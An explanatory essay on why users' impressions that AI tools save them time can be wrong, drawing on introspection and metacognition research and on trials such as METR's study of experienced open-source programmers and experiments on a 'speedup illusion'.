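# When to distrust your own impression that an AI tool is helping

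## What an impression of helpfulness is and where it comes from

An impression of helpfulness is a user's own sense, before anything has been measured, of how much an AI tool such as a chatbot, coding assistant or email drafting aid improved their work or the experience of doing it. Users act on these impressions when they renew a subscription, recommend a product to a colleague or hand over a task they used to do. Experiments have found that some of these impressions are badly wrong, occasionally even about whether the tool helped or hindered. The psychology that explains these errors mostly predates AI tools. It comes from a 1970s dispute over how well people know their own minds and from later research on how people judge their own memory.

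Marta, a hypothetical policy analyst, has to summarise a long consultation document. She pastes it into a chatbot, edits the draft and sends off the summary 50 minutes after she began. She feels that the tool saved her an hour.

### A comparison with one side missing

Marta's claim that the chatbot saved her an hour compares the time the summary took with the chatbot to the time it would have taken without it. She can measure the first with a clock. The second is a counterfactual, which she can never observe because she did the job only once, and if she repeated it by hand she would already know the document. The summary took 50 minutes with the chatbot, so her hour of savings depends on a guess that it would have taken 110 minutes without it.

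Any error in that guess produces an equal error in the estimated saving, but a larger one in percentage terms, because the saving is smaller than T₀. If she would really have needed 80 minutes, she overestimated T₀ by 37.5% and doubled the saving, from 30 minutes to 60. If she would have needed 45, the chatbot made her five minutes slower, though her afternoon might have felt no different. The guess also involves an unstated choice of baseline. "Without the tool" could mean writing from scratch, adapting last year's summary or asking a colleague who had already read the document, and each has its own T₀.

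Some of what Marta believes about her afternoon does not depend on any such guess. By introspection, which means attending to her own current mental states to learn about them, she can tell that the document bored her, that editing a draft was less draining than facing an empty page, and that she felt relief when the text appeared. Those are real benefits, and nobody is better placed to report them. But the counterfactual is not a mental state, so she cannot learn it by introspection. Nor can she learn about mistakes she has not noticed that way. If the chatbot got a figure wrong and she missed it, the summary feels as good to her as a correct one would.

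The cause of a person's own behaviour is a harder case, because people generally feel they know why they chose something or why a job went well.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested whether people know what influences their judgments. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which pair was of the best quality. The 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might be in the habit of holding out for later items, but did not claim to know the cause. They also conceded that some people may have denied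 the effect to avoid looking foolish.

They propose that a person who has to name a cause judges which causes would plausibly produce that kind of result, rather than remembering the mental process. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, but its place on a table is not. If this is right, an outsider who never saw the stockings should give much the same reasons as the person who chose.

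Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, read one-line descriptions of such details and guessed how each would affect their own judgement. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. For the applicant's intelligence, both the readers' reports (0.94) and the outsiders' guesses (0.98) correlated closely with the real effects. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.14.

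Critics later disputed the statistics of this experiment, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers did have some access to their reasons. The standard that Nisbett and Wilson drew from it is still useful. A person's account of their own behaviour is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it is more accurate than a stranger's guess. Someone who had only read the chatbot's advertising would just as readily say that it made Marta faster. Her account may well be true, since plausible causes are often the real ones, but her firsthand experience adds less support than she thinks.

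An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review comes close to a direct test of an impression of helpfulness. In 1931 the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The difficult solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a cue he had established was useless. All of these people credited the useless cue and denied that the moving cord had helped.

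Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that results like these count against certain questions, not against verbal reports in general. On their model, people can accurately report what they attend to while it is in short-term memory or just afterwards. Errors arise when a question asks for something that was never there, so that people have to infer an answer. They had strong evidence for accurate reporting in a card-sorting study by Dulany and O'Connell, where people stated the rule they were following as they sorted and put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also noticed, as others had not, that the people in Maier's study who failed to recall the hint were those who had reached the solution in a single step, while everyone who described several steps remembered it.

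Ericsson and Simon mainly objected that the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed often came too late or asked for a comparison that the person had never made. Someone who saw only one version of an experiment cannot remember why he behaved differently from people who saw another version. Nor can people remember how they would have reacted under different conditions, because, as Ericsson and Simon put it, "the information was never in memory."

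"How much longer would this have taken you without the chatbot?" has exactly that form. So Ericsson and Simon, who defend verbal reports, give the stronger reason to doubt Marta's estimate that she saved an hour. The two sides also agree more about what people can report than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and what they are feeling, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans far better than an observer does. Ericsson and Simon note that their own model gives nearly the same list. If Marta is asked halfway through whether the editing is tedious, her answer is good data, but her estimate of the time saved is an inference no matter when she is asked for it.

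### Ease as a clue

Psychologists study how people make such inferences as part of metacognition, which means judging one's own thinking, such as how likely an answer is to be right or how long a task will take. In Koriat's (1997) *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, people study pairs of words and estimate, after each pair, how likely they are to recall the second word when they later see the first. Koriat argued that learners base these estimates on cues, whereas an older theory held that they sense the strength of the memory directly. Some cues belong to the material (a related pair looks easy), some to the conditions of study, such as how often or how long the pair appeared, and some to the learner's own experience, above all how easily the word comes to mind.

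So such a judgement is only as accurate as the link between the cue and the outcome. In Koriat's four experiments, people weighted the cues unevenly. They took good account of how hard each pair was, but underestimated how much repetition and longer viewing would improve their recall. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a 2025 review, calls this cue-based account the most prominent of its kind and finds that most of the evidence supports it, although some brain-imaging results favour direct access. Ackerman's *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* extends the idea from memory to reasoning, which is closer to what people do with AI tools.

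In *Metacognition and Consciousness*, Koriat distinguishes two ways that cues can shape a judgement. A person may reason from a belief ("these tools are fast") or go by how the work felt, and the two can disagree. In one experiment he describes, learners predicted how many words they would recall, with each learner asked about only one delay (none, a day or a week). Their predictions were the same for all three delays. The group facing a week's delay expected to recall over half the words but recalled under a fifth. When the experimenters showed a new group all three delays and asked for an estimate at each, the estimates closely followed actual forgetting. People knew that memories fade, but they didn't use that knowledge in their predictions until they were asked about the delays together.

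Ease is normally a sensible cue. Answers that come to mind faster are more often correct, as Koriat (2008) notes in *Easy comes, easy goes?*, and people use that speed to decide how confident to be. Ease misleads when something changes it without changing the outcome. For example, in an experiment described in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, people thought they would remember words in large print better than words in small print. Size made no difference to their memory, and they still favoured the large words after the experimenters told them so. In a study by Kelley and Lindsay that Koriat reviews, people read a list of words before a general-knowledge quiz. Some were correct answers and some were plausible wrong ones. Both kinds came to mind faster during the quiz, and people gave both with more confidence.

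Sometimes the cue even misleads people. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, mentions very difficult questions to which the most common answer is wrong. On these questions, the answers people give more confidently are less likely to be right.

An AI tool changes how easy work feels almost by design, so ease may become a less reliable guide to whatever the user is judging by it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They had 836 people do short tasks, 24 in all, either alone or with a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took, and people then rated the effort. Effort ratings were 0.61 points lower with the assistant on a seven-point scale, but completion times did not differ overall. The correlation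 between effort and time was only 0.26.

Anyone in that experiment who assumed that easier work was faster would have been wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest that people do make this assumption and so overestimate how much time AI saves. They see the same mismatch in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, where programmers expected a speedup but worked 19% slower. They did not test whether people infer speed from ease, and because they compared separate groups, they cannot say whether the people who felt most relieved were the ones who misjudged the time. The relief was real either way. If Marta has made a mistake, it is in assuming that her relief means she saved time.

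### What users say they want help with

The research on reasons and the research on cues both predict that people will misdescribe what makes them want an AI tool. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. They used GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios covering every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, the reply would take much effort, the sender was important, and the request was routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft, for a total of 750 choices across the study. Participants then ranked the four features by importance.

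To infer reasons from choices, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each scenario i a strength πᵢ such that it beats scenario j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). They then correlated these strengths with the features. Effort was the strongest predictor, at 0.597, and the only statistically significant one. Sender importance and type of request each had a correlation of 0.244. Urgency had a correlation of roughly zero, even though participants ranked it first.

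Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. On a scale where 1 is most important, urgency had a mean rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants put the two nearly level. They were right that effort mattered, but wrong to rank urgency just ahead of it, since urgency had no measurable influence on average. Opposite effects may have cancelled out in that average, because urgency seemed to raise the appeal of AI help for routine emails and lower it for novel ones, though this difference was not statistically significant.

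People also mentioned urgency more often in the closing survey than when they justified each choice on the spot, mostly because they said more in the survey. Urgency came up in 20.3% of the on-the-spot comments, while 66% of people mentioned it in the survey. Lai and colleagues take this rise as a sign that people rebuild their reasons afterwards from whatever is most memorable, including deadlines. But the survey answers averaged 2.8 themes each, against 1.03 for the comments, and urgency's share of all themes rose only from about 20% to about 24%.

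The misjudgement also made little practical difference. A rule using the weights participants said they gave the four features picked the preferred email 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from their actual choices. Some participants may also have known their reasons and preferred not to give them. Lai and colleagues point out that "I need help with deadlines" sounds more professional than "I want to avoid the effort". The same doubt applies to the stockings study.

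The study still shows that these users could not reliably say which features of a task drew them to AI help, and that the prospect of less effort drew them. It did not measure whether the drafts would have been any good. But if people use a tool to avoid effort and then judge how much it helped by how much effort it saved, the tool will tend to seem successful regardless of its effect on the work.

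### Bias, resolution and calibration

An impression can be wrong in more than one way, and what a user can do about it depends on how it is wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate how many minutes a tool saved on the same five tasks, and someone knows the true figures, which no one does in practice.

| Task | True minutes saved | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a formula | −10 | 20 | 15 |
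| Replying to a client | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Drafting minutes | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Translating a memo | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Summarising a report | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| **Average** | **10** | **40** | **10** |
| **Bias** | | **+30** | **0** |
| **Correlation with the truth** | | **1.0** | **0.0** |

Bias is how far, and in which direction, judgements miss the truth on average. Ana's estimates are 30 minutes too high, so she believes the tool helped with the formula when it slowed her down by ten minutes. Resolution is how well judgements separate better cases from worse ones, regardless of bias. Ana's is perfect because she has all five tasks in the right order. Ben has no bias, so he gets the week's total right. But his estimates carry no information about which tasks the tool suits, so he cannot use them to decide what to give it tomorrow. Ana can use hers for that, and if she learns the size of her error,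 she can correct every estimate by subtracting 30 minutes.

Calibration is the match between stated estimates, or stated confidence, and what is then observed. Koriat treats it as the same thing as bias, which does no harm for many purposes, but the two can differ, as they do in Ben's estimates. On the two tasks where he says 15 minutes, the true average is zero, and on the two where he says 10, it is 25. His errors cancel over the week, so he has no overall bias, but neither estimate matches the true average for its tasks. Calibration, bias and resolution all describe a set of judgements. Marta's single one-hour estimate has an error of unknown size, but it has neither bias nor resolution until she has made more estimates and has something to compare them with.

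When Koriat's learners went through the same word list several times, their resolution improved but their calibration got worse. They became better at predicting which words they would remember and worse at predicting how many. In a later analysis that he reports, the correlation between prediction and recall rose from 0.54 on the first round to 0.82 on the third, while people became markedly underconfident.

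Those learners sat a test after every round. Users of AI tools seldom get a comparable test, and Nisbett and Wilson saw how easily people can keep believing a wrong theory without one. In their example, an insomniac blames stress for his poor sleep. He takes a bad night as confirmation, and when he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he concludes that stress has worn him out. Marta can just as easily blame the document for a slow afternoon with the chatbot. Familiarity alone may not help much either. In Lai and colleagues' study, frequent AI users understood their own preferences no better than people who rarely used it.

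The missing test has to come from an instrument, meaning here a record or test whose result does not depend on how the user feels about the tool. Examples are a timer, a grade from someone who does not know which drafts had AI help, and an exam that the user takes unaided. Marta's clock measures only T₁. Her best available estimate of T₀ is a timed record of similar summaries that she wrote without the chatbot. That estimate will be more reliable if she did not choose which summaries to write without the chatbot by her own sense of which jobs suit it.

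## Judging whether the tool saved time

Marta could not check whether the tool had saved her an hour because she wrote the summary only once. Someone who does many comparable tasks, some with a tool and some without, can time both groups and compare them. METR ran a trial of this kind with programmers in early 2025 and found that they thought the tool had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

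### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study of 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use any AI tools they wanted, or none, or had to work without generative AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

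The order of these steps matters. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, because it writes wordier code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial the list of tasks was already fixed when the coin fell, so the researchers could simply compare times. (A programmer could still do a task more thoroughly with AI, which is a question about value and not about speed.)

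They expressed the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, so the researchers estimated S with a regression that takes difficulty into account:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not, F is the programmer's own forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is noise. The effect is S = e^β − 1. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer before adjusting for F and 19% longer after.

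For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' forecasts implied that AI would save 24 minutes. After the trial, they estimated that it had saved 20. By the measured times, it added 19 minutes. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers to predict the result, and offered to pay them according to their accuracy. The economists predicted an average time saving of 39%, and the machine-learning researchers 38%.

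METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these programmers down by an amount that matters. It is much better evidence that they misjudged the effect, since even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from the saving they believed in. When explaining how it chose to present the result, METR (2025) likewise considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than a claim that AI slows programmers down.

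### What the programmers had to go on

The estimate of 20% came from one exit survey question about how much AI had changed the time needed to complete the experiment's tasks. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. Exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a programmer's last task. Ericsson and Simon objected to this kind of late, comparative question.

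But the programmers were much better placed than Marta to notice a slowdown. They had done tasks with and without the tool on the same project, and had logged how long each one took. Even so, the slowdown would have been hard to spot in their logs, because each of them had done only about 15 tasks, all different, some taking minutes and others hours. The researchers had to pool everyone's tasks and adjust for difficulty to estimate the 19% difference.

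The expert predictions can serve as the stranger's guess in Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge. The programmers' 20% was closer to the truth than the experts' 38% and 39%, so they knew something the experts didn't. But most of that advantage was already in their forecasts. Their average estimate was only four points more accurate after they did the work, and even this improvement is uncertain, because the forecast combines estimates for individual tasks, while the later figure comes from a single overall question.

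### Who held the clock

The measured times were also self-reported. For each task, the programmers recorded their minutes of active work before and after a colleague reviewed the code. These records can still be evidence that people misjudge time, because logging how long a task took doesn't require guessing how long it would have taken without the tool.

Becker and colleagues also checked the programmers' reported times against screen recordings, which the programmers usually made as they worked. The total length of the recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. The recordings are not a fully independent check, because the programmers made them themselves and often did not record small changes after a review. But a bias in the reported times would only matter if it differed between tasks with AI and tasks without. Programmers who believed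 that AI was saving them time would, if anything, tend to report too few minutes for the tasks where they used it, which would have hidden part of the slowdown.

Twenty-seven tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in an average for the time spent on changes after review. When they tried extreme assumptions in each direction, they still found slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Logs like these suit someone who does one task at a time, but METR later found that they work less well for someone who does other work while an AI agent runs.

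### Why AI slowed these programmers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and judged five of them likely to contribute. Four concern the setting and the tools:

- The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and AI seemed to slow them more on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and programmers reported that AI performed worse in such surroundings.
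- The AI's output was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced.
- Much of what a good change depended on was unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work.

The fifth factor is over-optimism about AI. Programmers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so those who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the tasks would then have taken about as long as the ones that didn't allow AI. Their mistaken impression that AI was helping probably contributed to the slowdown, because it kept them using the tool.

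Preferring easier work, even if it was slower, might explain why many of the programmers kept using AI, but it does not explain why they reported that it saved them 20% of their time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though one noticed no difference, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that METR had given them, after the trial. But someone who knowingly accepted slower work in return for less effort would not report having saved time.

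The slowdown was measured in a particular setting and period. The programmers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and later data point towards a speedup. For example, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff, which it treats as a soft upper bound. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Even among the programmers studied, their estimates suggest that AI made about a quarter faster.

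### Objections to the trial

In a blog post also called *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the software developer Simon Willison suspects that the programmers were still learning to work with AI. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the one person with over 50 hours of experience in it was faster with AI. Willison quotes a reply from Nate Rush, one of the researchers, who says some earlier studies found speedups among people who had no more experience with their tools than these programmers had. Rush adds that long practice with AI could make programmers worse at working without it, which would increase the measured speedup even if AI had become no more useful to them.

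The evidence for a learning curve also weakened after publication. A second programmer, who was slower with AI, told the researchers about having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including this programmer's tasks would reduce the speedup among experienced users from roughly 25% to about zero. Even if inexperience slowed the programmers down, it would not explain why they thought they were working fast.

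The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* that this design cannot measure a precise speedup, because one task can affect how long the same programmer takes over another. He would report only the averages and the spread for the two groups of tasks, but those averages show a larger slowdown than the regression does. His objection is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 19%, but the true effect would have to be 39 points lower for the programmers' impression to have been right. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant similarly doubts that the study is very clean, but finds it "quite plausible" that AI slowed programmers on these selected tasks while they thought it was speeding them up.

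### Do programmers always overestimate?

Reviews of research on AI-assisted programming find that self-reported gains tend to look larger than measured ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, finds the most positive results in studies of perceived productivity and many more neutral and negative ones in studies with objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a spread of about 70 percentage points, with self-reported gains and vendors' claims at the top and independent measurements at the bottom.

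Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied its own staff, who reported a gain of 50%. The second review goes too far when it attributes the difference between this result and METR's to the method of measurement alone, on the grounds that both groups used models from the same period. The groups also worked on different code and chose their tasks in different ways, and they were different people, so some of the difference may be real. METR's trial is more convincing evidence that the method matters, because the same people provided both the estimate and the times.

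*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a clear counterexample, an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which freelance programmers finished a set task 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The task was to write a very basic web server that would pass tests the programmers could see, which suits an AI tool about as well as any programming task could. So people don't always overestimate the time AI saves. They may guess a moderate saving regardless of how much the tool helps, which would be too high when the tool suits the work badly and too low when it suits the work well. Two trials are not enough to establish this, but it would fit Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people report what seems plausible.

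### The speedup illusion on short tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (May 2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues looked for the same error in everyday tasks, using three studies with a total of 2,691 people. In the study that measured time savings, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them alone and with AI. A second group of 1,001 people did four tasks each while a hidden timer ran, and were randomly assigned to work alone or with a chat assistant running GPT-4o. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes to do alone, and included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist, summarising a 200-word article and writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle.

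| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI (T₀) | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| With AI (T₁) | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| **Saving (T₀ − T₁)** | **55.7 s** | **7.5 s** |

Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion, meaning that people expect AI to save more time than it does. With P₀ and P₁ as the predicted times without and with AI, the illusion is present when

P₀ − P₁ > T₀ − T₁

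The size of the error is the difference between the two sides, which can be rearranged to show where it comes from:

(P₀ − T₀) + (T₁ − P₁) = 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2 seconds

Almost nine tenths of the error comes from underestimating the time with AI. People predicted their unaided time about right, and the difference of 5.3 seconds was not statistically significant. (One inequality in the paper's text is reversed. It gives the predicted time with AI as greater than the actual time, but the paper's data show the opposite.) The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant either.

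People expected help from another person to save less time than help from AI. Yu and colleagues asked some participants to imagine getting help from another, highly intelligent participant. Those participants predicted that the help would shorten a task only from 94 seconds to 83.

People using AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading and using the reply, which together made up practically all of the 86.2 seconds the task took. Waiting for the model took little time; Yu and colleagues measured the wait at 2.89 seconds in a companion study. On average, people had predicted that the whole task with AI would take 43.3 seconds, less than they spent on writing prompts alone.

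Asking an AI tool for help and reading its reply take time even when the task is tiny. On the easier version of each task, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with AI. AI saved 89 seconds on the five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on editing a longer text, but added 35 seconds when people had to name the colour that white and black make. The tool helped when a short request produced a lot of text, but not when the request took longer than the answer.

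### Practice did not correct the error

Using the tool may strengthen the illusion rather than dispel it. In the third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. The group that started with AI also agreed less strongly that doing the tasks alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a stronger speedup illusion.

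The effect on beliefs is milder than that description suggests. People in general still agreed, correctly, that these easy tasks were faster to do alone. Having used AI made them less sure of this but did not change their minds. Two tasks are also very little practice, and the researchers measured the effect immediately. One participant said, "I used AI because it was there," so some of the extra use may just be inertia.

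People may also underestimate how often they use AI for small tasks. In the first study, the 498 people who could choose freely used AI on 47% of the tasks, while people in the prediction group said they would use it on 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. More than a fifth of people asked the chatbot what day it would be two days after a Monday, although almost nobody had predicted doing so. Someone estimating how much time AI saves them in a week could easily forget these small requests, which probably save no time.

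### Why time with AI seems shorter

The companion study, with 1,237 people, found the same pattern. On average, people predicted their unaided times to within three seconds but underestimated their times with AI by almost a minute. The two studies share authors, a recruitment platform and most of their design. Their sample sizes and some of their tasks differ (one asked for ten Olympic medallists and the other for five), which suggests two rounds of data collection. But neither paper mentions the other or reports whether any of the same people took part in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be.

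Yu and colleagues propose in the companion study that people can monitor their own work but not the tool's. Someone adding up numbers has a sense of how hard the sum is and how far along they are, but not of what goes on inside a language model. This would explain why people predict well how long a task will take them alone, but badly how long it will take with AI.

This explanation, at least in its simple form, is less convincing given how the time was spent. The model worked for only about three seconds, so nearly all the time that people failed to foresee was spent on their own prompting and reading. The explanation may still be partly right, because people can't easily know how much reading a reply will need before they see it. On one logic problem in the companion study, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used GPT-4o took nearly two minutes longer than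 those who worked alone. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow.

Their other suggestion is that people mistake lower effort for less time, but the larger paper also gives some reason to doubt that this explains people's time predictions. People predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly (1.76 on a seven-point scale, against an actual 1.74) but overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66 against 2.36). Their time predictions were more accurate for working alone than for working with AI. If people based their time predictions on expected effort, the two sets of errors should look more alike. Effort could still mislead people after the work, when they can remember how easy it felt, but neither study asked people afterwards how long they thought a task had taken.

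The papers also differ on how reliably AI reduces effort. In the companion paper, Yu and colleagues conclude that it always does. In the larger paper, effort fell by a similar amount, 0.62 points, when people were randomly assigned to use AI. In the two studies where people could choose, AI users reported slightly more effort than non-users, by 0.12 and 0.11 points. This is probably because people turned to AI when they found a task hard, in which case the extra effort came from the task, not the tool. The randomized comparison is better evidence, and it supports the idea that AI makes short tasks feel easier without making them much faster.

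### Which time judgements are suspect

Yu and colleagues again compared separate groups, so their results describe averages, not individuals. They also recruited paid online participants, who had little personal stake in the tasks. Most importantly, their main result concerns predictions, whereas people usually form an impression of a tool's helpfulness during or after the work. The best evidence about such impressions is still the exit survey of METR's 16 programmers.

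The errors will not be the same size in other work. Prompting and reading take up a large share of a one-minute task but may take up very little of a day-long one. A newer model than GPT-4o could give answers that need less reading or correcting, though the user would still have to write the request.

This evidence casts the most doubt on moderate estimates of time saved on work that the person already does quickly and well. METR's programmers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but the true figure was 119%, about one and a half times as much. Someone whose estimate is off by the same proportion has saved time only if they believe they saved more than a third. In Yu and colleagues' larger study, the predictions were off by a factor of about 2.1, so the predicted saving would have to be more than half. These are averages from two particular settings, and the Copilot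 users erred in the other direction, so the averages aren't a reliable way to correct an individual's estimate. Still, errors this large are a reason to doubt a belief that AI cut an hour's work to 50 minutes much more than a belief that it cut a week's work to an afternoon.

Marta's estimate falls in between. She thinks the chatbot reduced 110 minutes of work to 50, or 45% of the original time. If she is as far off as METR's programmers were, the true figure is about 68%. The summary would then have taken her 74 minutes by hand, and the chatbot would have saved her 24 minutes instead of an hour. She has at least avoided the main error in Yu and colleagues' data, because she timed the work with AI instead of guessing.

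Other time judgements in these studies were fairly accurate. People's predictions of how long short, familiar tasks would take them without AI were about right on average, and the programmers' logs agreed with their screen recordings. The programmers also forecast reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and they had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The groups of tasks in that comparison are small, so it only suggests that the programmers' estimates, like Ana's, had some resolution despite their bias.

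## Judging whether faster work was more valuable work

Suppose Marta is right about speed this time. Since she got the chatbot, she has started making a slide deck to go with each summary. She has timed herself, and a deck takes ten minutes with the chatbot and three hours by hand. She concludes that every deck saves her nearly three hours. But she made no decks before she had the chatbot, because they weren't worth three hours to her, so each deck actually adds ten minutes to her work.

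She didn't make decks by hand when each one took three hours, so a deck is worth less than whatever else she could do in that time. She makes them now that each takes ten minutes, so if she spends her time sensibly, a deck is worth at least as much as whatever else she could do in ten minutes. Its value could be anywhere between those limits, even though the tool makes her 18 times faster at making decks.

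Tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick seem to be common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Their examples included interactive data dashboards and small repairs to untidy code. The research group Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to do the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days included work estimated to take more than 24 hours. No engineer would have done that much in a day without AI, so Epoch AI treats its estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved.

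### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which a tool raises speed or value compared with working without it. In a May 2026 note, METR separates three versions of uplift. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" are what the same person does in a typical day now, whether or not AI helps.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
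- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work.

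| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old tasks** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | +33% |
| **New tasks** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | +50% |

To calculate the uplift in value, METR has to assume what the work is worth. It uses √(documents × pull requests), which makes each kind of work worth more when there is more of the other. The day's value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or by about 41%.

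The increase in value must fall between the other two figures because the engineer could have chosen differently. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of everything in the old mix, which would have been worth 33% more. The engineer preferred the new mix, so the gain must be at least 33%. Without AI, the new mix would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight. The engineer preferred to do four of each, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, which means the gain is at most 50%.

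The gap widens when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Someone who correctly worked out that a day's output would once have taken three days would overestimate the gain if they concluded that the day had become three times as valuable.

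There is no limit to how far off this can be. In *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the name "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that a person would never have done at the old level of effort but does in quantity once AI makes them easy. Marta's decks are Cadillac tasks, and so are the personal apps that one of the two researchers began building when a Claude model became able to produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken him months, and he writes that the change "can feel like a huge increase", though he thinks the gain in value is modest. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were worth little relative to the effort.

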